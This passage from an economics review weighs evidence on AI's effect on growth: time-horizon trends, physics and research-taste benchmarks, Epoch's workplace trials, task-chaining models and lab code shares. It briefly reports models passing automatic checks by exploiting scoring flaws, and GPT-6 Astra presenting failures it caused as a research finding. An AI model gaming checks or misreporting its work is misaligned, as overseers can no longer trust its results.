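That adjustment is hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. Its makers fixed the scale by setting one model at about 130 and another at 150. Dividing a price by such a score is like dividing it by a temperature in Celsius, where the result would change if the temperature were in Fahrenheit. A better measure would be the cost of doing a particular task to a given standard. That cost might well have fallen faster, because new models can do some jobs that GPT-4 could not do with any number of tokens. The trend also leaves out the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which cost $1.37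 per million tokens at its launch in January 2025, on the grounds that its price was a strategy for entering the market.

AI's income share is harder still to measure, because most firms rent AI through the cloud. If a law firm bought its own servers and used them to review contracts, statisticians would count the income from them as a return on the law firm's capital. If it instead pays an AI company $1 million for the same service, they count the payment as a purchase of supplies, like paper, and record the return on the capital at the AI company. AI's share of income therefore looks large at the companies that sell it and small everywhere else. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats some long-term contracts for dedicated hardware as investment by the user, but not ordinary pay-per-use access.

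The two errors roughly cancel for the economy as a whole, so cloud computing is not a good explanation for the fall in computers' share. But cloud computing does make it hard to tell whether AI has spread beyond the technology industry. Profits are another complication, because if a few AI companies can charge well above cost, capital's share of income will rise for reasons unrelated to how easily AI replaces labor.

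A falling rental price is not evidence of fast growth either. Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI could become much cheaper and spread widely with little effect on output if the tasks it did were not the ones limiting production. They consider their estimates consistent with weak links and with firms having invested too little in reorganizing their work around AI. Firms can reorganize within a few years, but a task that machines can't do could limit output for much longer.

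### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used several economic trends to test whether growth was about to take off. He thought the answer depended mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. If it can do so easily, cheaper computing should eventually raise both the capital share and productivity growth. He found that the capital share had been rising but productivity growth had not sped up, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

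Jones and Tonetti's data extend part of this comparison to 2023, when the capital share in private business reached 42 percent, compared with an average of 35 percent since 1950. That increase is consistent with movement toward a takeoff, but automation can raise the share even with σ below 1, and higher profit margins could explain some of the increase. Automation slowed slightly after 2000, when an approaching takeoff should have sped it up. The income share of computer hardware also fell, although it should have been among the first to rise if information were easily replacing everything else.

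## How much human work AI systems can do when tested

Controlled tests directly measure what AI systems can do by giving them work that people have done or know how to judge. National trends can't show this, because firms may take years to adopt a machine that already works. Test results from late 2026 vary widely. The best model solved nearly every calculation that a group of physicists set, but no model met the standard that one research group expects of its own employees.

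### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

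*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

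The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But people work at very different speeds, and a systematic error as large as the spread between them would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be 12 or 62 hours in reality. Long tasks are also expensive to time. The previous set of tasks included 31 that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

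Horizons also depend on which tasks METR includes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites a horizon of about 12 hours on the previous set of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year. Had that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 70 hours by November, rather than the 27 hours measured on the new set. Progress didn't necessarily slow, because the new tasks are harder and the 95 percent confidence interval on the old estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this guess was much too conservative, but it was close to the result on the new tasks.

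The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models have horizons well above 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks can't explain their recent progress.

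### Physics calculations and the choice of experiments

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. One is to find the size of the structures that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The answers are numbers too specific to guess, so a program can grade them. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and an expert in a neighboring field considerably longer. No group of people took the test for comparison.

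OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write code, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but each time the error turned out to be in the expert's solution. They ran each model only once, so a repeat could change the scores slightly.

Most of the problems apply known methods to a new case, much like an exercise for a graduate student starting research. Before physicists reach such a calculation, they have to build a theory, ask an interesting question about it and turn the question into equations. From experience, Chandra and colleagues think current AI systems are bad at choosing worthwhile problems and rarely switch to a simpler, related problem when the original is too hard, but they have not measured either tendency.

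*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this judgment: deciding what experiments to run once someone else has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting data for training a model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the result to plan the next experiment. The limit is 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same coding agent and limit to 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

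The main score compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. These rates can differ so much because the last improvements in an experiment often take the most computing time. A slightly better researcher may therefore match the expert's final result in far fewer hours without improving on it much.

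Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models a fast and accurate way to score their attempts, which researchers rarely have in real work. When they withheld it on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts also had this way to score their attempts, and might have done worse without it.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 model submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't show a human advantage. Chandra and colleagues also note that AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The lack of invention on these eight tasks is therefore weak evidence of a general limit on AI systems.

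### Work held to an employer's standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch graded the results by the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could hand the task to the model. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria on average. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or asked for revisions.

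Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

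Epoch drops tasks from its list once models can do them, which leaves mostly tasks that AI fails, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The trial shows that Epoch still needs people for the tasks on its list, but it doesn't measure what share of Epoch's work those tasks make up.

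Other tests cover a wider range of paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce documents, spreadsheets and other work typical of 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals compare each piece of work with a human professional's version, without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human version in just under half of the comparisons.

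The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects.

Both results predate several generations of models, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But they came out within about a month of each other, so most of the gap between nearly 50 percent and 2.5 percent must come from differences between the tests. GDPval supplies the relevant files and asks for a clearly specified piece of work. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture and game development, where the work often takes longer and its parts have to fit together.

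Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing new models, but it can't show how much of the whole economy's work AI can do. GDPval's broader selection is more useful for that.

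### Why a high score may not mean that AI can replace people

AI systems perform best on tasks with answers that a program can check, partly because developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of ability show faster progress since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

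METR's November tests also included tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. In an earlier assessment, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

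Automatic checks can also give credit for bad work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR's previous tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate. A model can sometimes pass a check without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in how the scoring program measures success.

#### Reliability

Many jobs consist of a chain of steps that all have to be right. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

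$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

For the whole chain to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

A model's 50 percent horizon can be much longer than the tasks it completes reliably. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work. If its 50 percent horizon is 27 hours, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, 95 percent of the time on tasks of about 2 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of less than half an hour. An employer who needed 99 percent reliability could give the model very little of the work that a 27-hour horizon suggests it can do.

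Models can check their work and try again, as people do. The table shows the effect on the ten-step job if the model retries a step once whenever it notices an error, the retry also succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the model never mistakes a correct step for an error.

| Share of errors the model notices | Chance that all ten steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half | 77% |
| 80 percent | 89% |
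| All | 98% |

Retrying therefore helps a lot if the model can recognize its mistakes. In programming, a failed test reveals an error, but GPT-6 Astra would have had no comparable sign that its output limit had ruined Epoch's pilot experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured the random variation and ignored gains smaller than that. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them unreliable judges of when to try again.

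Errors can also depend on one another, and multiplying the success rates of the steps then gives the wrong probability of completing the whole task. In a set of linked physics problems, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 made an early sign error that carried through to the later answers. A retry that repeated the same reasoning would probably repeat the error.

But newer models make better use of long attempts. In TasteVal, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing time, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

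#### Context

Tests usually consist of self-contained problems, but employees also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as what a particular client dislikes or why a previous attempt failed. Code that works can also be unsuitable for its project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests, because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's conventions.

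Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on METR's tests with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own research work. At 80 percent success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the test-based horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which could explain some of the gap.

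#### Cost

AI is already far cheaper than people on many of the tasks it can complete. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Both figures include the coding agent and the chip.

Having a person check an AI's work can cost far more than the work itself. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour, so an hour spent checking a physics answer would cost about 50 times as much as producing it with GPT-6 Astra. Cheaper AI will save a firm little until the firm trusts the output enough to stop checking it.

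The best models can also be too expensive for low-value work. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A firm could use a cheaper model, but would often have to accept more errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about 75 cents per physics problem but solved only 27 of the 50.

Speed also matters, especially when someone is waiting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

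#### Physical work

All the tasks described so far require only a computer. Even the physics problem about fluid flow calls for a simulation, without building or measuring anything. Perfect scores on these tests would therefore not show whether AI can do the work that people can't do remotely, which earns half of all labor income under Jones and Tonetti's rough assumption.

Robots have done much worse on comparable tests. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, competitors programmed a simulated robot to do 50 household tasks, and the winning entry earned 26 percent of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. A simulation also leaves out difficulties such as worn parts and unfamiliar houses. The result is evidence that robots were far from replacing household workers in 2025, but it is about a year old and gives little indication of how quickly they have improved since.

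### How quickly the remaining gap could close

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. A 27-hour horizon would become 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. According to Metavert, METR's horizons at 80 percent success have grown at about the same rate as those at 50 percent. If horizons at 95 percent success also grow at that rate, the 2-hour horizon in the earlier calculation would become 20 hours a year later. AI systems that seem too unreliable for many jobs today could therefore become reliable enough fairly soon.

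This projection is most credible for software tasks with checkable answers, since METR measured the trend on those. Progress could be slower where success is harder to define. WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch AI's April comparison that showed no acceleration. On it, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for such conditions, in which case progress could speed up once they do. It is also possible that progress did accelerate, but that there was too little data from before reasoning models to show it.

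Epoch's trials of AI systems on its own work have had mixed results. The average score rose from 65 percent for Fable 5.1 to 82 percent for Fable 5.2, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same 65 percent as GPT-6 Astra. Two trials less than a month apart can't establish a trend. Even another large rise in the average might not free Epoch's staff from any task, because one serious error can mean that someone has to redo the work.

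## What happens when people and AI share the work

In ordinary workplaces, AI usually does part of a job and a person does the rest. Whether the human part limits output depends on how people use the time they save, including how much of it they spend checking the AI's work.

### When AI takes over part of a job

In some jobs, one bad step spoils the whole result. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory* models such jobs by giving each task a quality, which is the percentage of the product's maximum value expected to remain after a given worker does that task. The qualities multiply, so if a worker does three tasks at 80 percent quality, the product is expected to keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of its maximum value.

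In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

A hypothetical lawyer spends 36 hours on a deal, split equally between reviewing the contract, drafting changes and negotiating. She does a task at 80 percent quality in 12 hours and at 90 percent in 18. The deal's value depends on the three qualities multiplied together, so it starts at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent of its maximum. If software takes over the review, also at 80 percent quality, she can spend 18 hours on each of the other two tasks. The value then rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65 percent of the maximum, about a quarter more than before, even though the software reviews the contract no better than she did.

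Once the firm has automated the review, it should require better software before automating the drafting. Software for the review was worth using at any quality above 63 percent, if we ignore its price. Software for the drafting would have to reach about 85 percent, because the lawyer now drafts well and would gain little from concentrating on negotiation alone. The value of automating a task depends on which other tasks machines already do, and comparing person and machine one task at a time leaves this out. Gans and Goldfarb also show that a firm may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually.

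They find that labor income can rise while automation is partial, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. In the example, the lawyer might share in the extra value of the deal, but if every law firm buys the same software, competition could pass most of that value to clients. The gain to workers also depends on some tasks remaining for people to do. Imas points out that jobs made up of only a few tasks are more at risk.

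Many forecasts of job losses use exposure scores, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do. If AI can do seven of a job's ten tasks, its score on a simple count is 70 percent. But someone who can spend the whole week on the other three tasks may be worth more to the employer than before. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that these scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

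The O-ring model does not by itself imply a low σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, because task contributions are also multiplied together when σ is 1. In Kremer's version, output is limited because quality can't exceed 100 percent. If perfect software did both the review and the drafting, the lawyer could spend all 36 hours negotiating, and the deal would reach 95 percent of its maximum value, less than twice the original 51 percent. She could instead negotiate three deals for 12 hours each, at 80 percent quality, and produce nearly five times as much value as before. How much the last human task limits output therefore depends partly on whether there are more clients to serve.

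### Why firms may stop at partial automation

Firms may keep people on part of a task even when a machine could do all of it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, attribute this to the cost of accuracy. More data and computing power make AI more accurate, but each improvement costs more than the last.

For instance, a firm might spend $100,000 a year on product inspectors. A $10,000 system that does 80 percent of the work would cut the total cost to $30,000, including $20,000 for the remaining labor. If a system that does all of the work costs $60,000, the firm is better off with the cheaper system and a few inspectors.

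Li and colleagues estimated these costs for 420 tasks that involve computer vision, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work has to be. They found that, for firms that develop their own systems, automation would be cost-effective for about 11 percent of the labor cost of these tasks. Most of the savings came from partial automation.

They think partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a step toward full automation. But the result depends heavily on how many firms share the cost. If a hundred firms split the cost of the $60,000 system, each pays $600, and full automation becomes much cheaper than keeping inspectors. Li and colleagues find that sharing one system across the economy makes far more automation worthwhile and leaves people only a small part of each automated task. Companies that sell access to large AI models already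 spread their development costs over many customers, so the 11 percent figure is probably a poor guide to how much office work such models will take over.

### The order of the steps

Even when AI does a step well, someone may have to give it instructions and check the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study how this affects which steps firms automate. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a sequence an AI chain.

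A longer chain needs no more checking, but it is more likely to fail. If the worker repeats the request until the result is acceptable, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

where $t$ is the time needed to make one request and check the result, and each $q$ is the chance that AI gets a particular step right. Suppose a request and check take 30 minutes, and AI succeeds at the analysis and the report 80 percent of the time each. The data scientist then spends 47 minutes on average. If AI also finds the data, with a 90 percent chance of success, the average rises to 52 minutes.

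Adding the data search to the chain therefore adds 5 minutes of human time. The data scientist might need 20 minutes to do the search alone and 28 minutes to do it with AI as a separate step, because of the extra check. The data scientist should do the search if it is a separate step, but AI should do it if AI is already doing the steps after it.

The benefit of AI thus depends on whether the steps suited to it come one after another. A lecturer can hand over a block of preparation, such as background research and slides, and check it once. A tutor needs similar help at scattered moments during a conversation with a student, so delegating it saves less.

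Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining a US government list of the tasks in each occupation with ratings of what AI could do and records of what people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. They found that the steps AI performed tended to come in consecutive blocks. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighboring steps.

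This is useful evidence that the order of work matters, but a GPT model generated the order of steps for each occupation. If it tended to put similar steps next to each other, AI use would appear in blocks even without any reduction in checking. The comparison of similar steps in different occupations is more convincing because this problem affects it less.

#### Sudden gains

Better AI may do little for productivity until it is good enough for firms to reorganize work around it. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives AI a probability of $\alpha^d$ of completing a step, where α is the AI's quality and $d$ is the step's difficulty. Suppose a person needs an hour to do a chain of five steps, each with a difficulty of 1. If each attempt by AI takes the person 30 minutes to request and check, using AI saves time only if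 it completes the whole chain more than half the time, which requires α to be above about 0.87. Raising α from 0.80 to 0.87 therefore saves no time, but raising it from 0.87 to 0.95 cuts the person's time from an hour to an average of 39 minutes.

*Workflows and Automation* describes a similar pattern that results from learning. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, so a radiologist might keep reading easy scans to stay good at hard ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore adds little output, because workers still do some of them for practice. Automating the rest adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

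If these models are right, small gains from AI today are compatible with complementarity but are weak evidence that later gains will also be small. The models also imply that we can't measure the economy's σ by studying a single workplace. In the Demirer model, each firm needs every step in fixed proportions, so σ inside the firm is zero. But firms use AI in different ways, so when their output is added up, the economy-wide production function can have a higher elasticity between manual and AI-assisted labor.

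### What people use AI for

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed data on how people divide work with AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify a million anonymized conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from its application programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples are from November 2025.

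In 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations, the user worked on something with Claude or learned from it (assistance), and in 45 percent, Claude did most of the task (delegation). Delegation had exceeded assistance in August, so the trend was not steady. About three-quarters of API use was delegation, according to Korinek and colleagues. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that programming work was continuing to move from assisted chat to automated API use. Chat data alone would therefore understate how much people delegate.

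Claude use is concentrated in a few kinds of work. The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 32 percent of API records, and fixing software errors was the most common in both. Across all of Anthropic's reports so far, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations.

But counting tasks can be misleading. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the data, yet one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their time, and Claude does it well. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear in the data, but their most time-consuming one, hands-on laboratory research, does not.

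People seem to get more out of AI when they stay involved. In the API data, Claude's success rate fell to 50 percent on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. Appel and colleagues extrapolate that on Claude.ai it would fall to 50 percent only at about 19 hours. They suggest this is because users break long tasks into smaller steps and correct mistakes along the way. The gap may overstate the benefit of supervision, since people choose which tasks to bring to each service and may avoid those they expect to fail. The success rates are also Claude's own estimates, based on the transcripts.

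### From saved time to productivity growth

Appel and colleagues used these data to estimate how much Claude could raise US productivity if it became widely used. They asked Claude how long each task would take with and without AI. On Claude.ai, tasks requiring a high school education went about 9 times faster with AI, and tasks requiring a college degree went about 12 times faster. They then weighted the time savings by each task's importance in the economy and spread the total over ten years.

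| Assumption | Extra labor productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 |
| σ = 1 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1, allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| σ = 0.5, allowing for failures | 0.6–0.8 |

With σ at 0.5, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up cut the estimated gain by at least half. Allowing for failures then makes less difference than at σ = 1. The lower figures in the last three rows are for API use, which is concentrated in fewer tasks and leaves more of each job unchanged.

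In this calculation, σ applies only to the tasks within an occupation. The calculation therefore accounts for a teacher who plans lessons faster with AI but still has to spend as much time in the classroom. It leaves out cases where one occupation holds back another, as when architects design houses faster but builders can't keep up. If occupations are complements too, the gains would be smaller.

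The estimate also depends on how Appel and colleagues treat rare tasks. They counted only tasks with at least 200 observations in a million, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8 points. The match is therefore not independent support for the earlier estimate. When they included every task with at least 15 observations, the gain rose to about 5 points a year. Adding even 5 points to normal growth of about 2 percent would leave growth below 10 percent a year.

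#### Gains in field trials

Field trials suggest much smaller savings on each task than the earlier estimate from Claude conversations. That estimate was 1.6 log points, or nearly five times as much output from the same labor. Korinek and colleagues assume a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 log points on the tasks where people use AI, or about 35 to 57 percent more output, based on field trials and studies of leading firms.

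At σ = 1, the total gain is proportional to the log gain on each task, so replacing 1.6 with the range from the trials would reduce the productivity estimate from 1.8 points a year to between 0.3 and 0.5. The larger estimate may miss time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. But several of the trials are from 2025 or earlier and used weaker models than today's.

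### How much work AI does now

As a starting point for their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues estimated how much of the economy's work AI was doing in mid-2026 by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay, which they put at 14 percent. It comes from a measure of how much working time goes to tasks with significant use of Claude, which averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others.

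The second number is how often people use AI when they do one of those tasks. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI. Weighted by employment, the figure was higher, at 32 percent, because large firms were more likely to use it. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks. But a firm that uses AI for some contracts still has people review other contracts without it, so Korinek and colleagues set this number at 10 percent.

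$$0.14 \times 0.10 = 0.014$$

By this estimate, AI takes part in about 1.4 percent of the work that people did before it arrived. If AI raised productivity in that work as much as it did in field trials, it would have raised TFP by only about 0.3 percent in total.

The 14 percent is conservative, because it counts assisting at half weight and leaves out tasks with little use. The 10 percent is a judgment that could easily be too low by a factor of two or three. If AI did every instance of the affected tasks at the firms that use it (32 percent of firms, weighted by employment), the result would be 0.14 × 0.32, or 4.5 percent. Doubling the 14 percent, as if all measured use were assisting and deserved full weight, would raise this to 9 percent.

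All these figures are below the threshold of about 13 percent at which growth explodes in the model by Davidson and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because their threshold counts tasks that AI takes over from people, while the 1.4 percent includes tasks that people do with AI's help. If half of the use is delegation, AI has taken over about 0.7 percent. The threshold also assumes that σ is 1 and that AI does the same share of production and of each kind of research.

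On these numbers, AI does far too little work for a growth explosion to have begun, even under assumptions that favor one. That may change soon. If the 1.4 percent doubled every year, it would pass 13 percent in a little over three years.

### Inside AI laboratories

AI companies have probably come closer to full automation than any other workplace. Their employees know the technology well, nearly all the work is on computers, and much of it is programming, which AI does better than most other kinds of work. If tasks that only people can do still limit progress there, they probably limit it elsewhere too.

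AI now writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by fall 2025 and then to 75 percent, with human developers reviewing the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

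Writing eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as much progress. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value, since AI may write more than a task requires.

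People may become the bottleneck when they have to check AI's work. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that code review is the next thing to slow software teams. An engineer who used to spend 5 hours a week reviewing code would need 40 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a similar problem in science, where AI can propose more ideas than researchers know how to validate.

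AI made 91.3 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September 2026, according to published company figures cited in Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to the shared code, needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts.

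Three brief instructions are enough to put a change in the 88 percent, even if AI then does hours of programming, so the figure does not measure the share of the work that people do. It does show that most changes still need a person's attention, which could limit progress if that attention is scarce.

#### Whether research has sped up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of AI capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

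By late November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI improves itself without people.

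Both statements could be true. AI may be supplying much of the extra research effort needed to keep progress steady as new ideas get harder to find. Companies can also release models more often without making more progress each year. The October report described a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave his opinion in an interview about a product line he leads, so the report is better evidence on whether progress had sped up by then.

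Data from OpenAI point the other way. In November 2026, METR analyzed the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (in this case, OpenAI's own code) after its initial training. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

This striking acceleration happened while people still supervised the research, which may suggest that partial automation can speed up AI progress a great deal. But the loss would also fall faster if OpenAI used much more computing power or if its researchers had a few unusually good ideas, and the trend alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. Better prediction of code also may not bring an equally large improvement in the work a model can do.

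If progress at a laboratory has not sped up, a shortage of human attention is only one possible reason. Huxiu points out that training a large model takes months and new data centers have to wait for chips and construction. Such delays could slow research even if AI did all the thinking and programming.

A laboratory where AI did much more of the work would still not be enough for an economy-wide takeoff in the Davidson model. If we treat DeepMind's 11.9 percent as the automated share of software research and use 1.4 percent for everything else, the weighted sum is about 0.21, and it has to exceed 1. Even this estimate is generous, because programming is one part of software research. Hardware research has the largest weight in the sum, and the share of code that AI writes at a software laboratory is a poor guide to how much of the work of designing and making better chips AI can do.

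## What national statistics show so far

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for the United States, but less than half of the 10 percent a year that would count as transformative. This rate is also based on only three months, in which the economy grew by about 1.1 percent.

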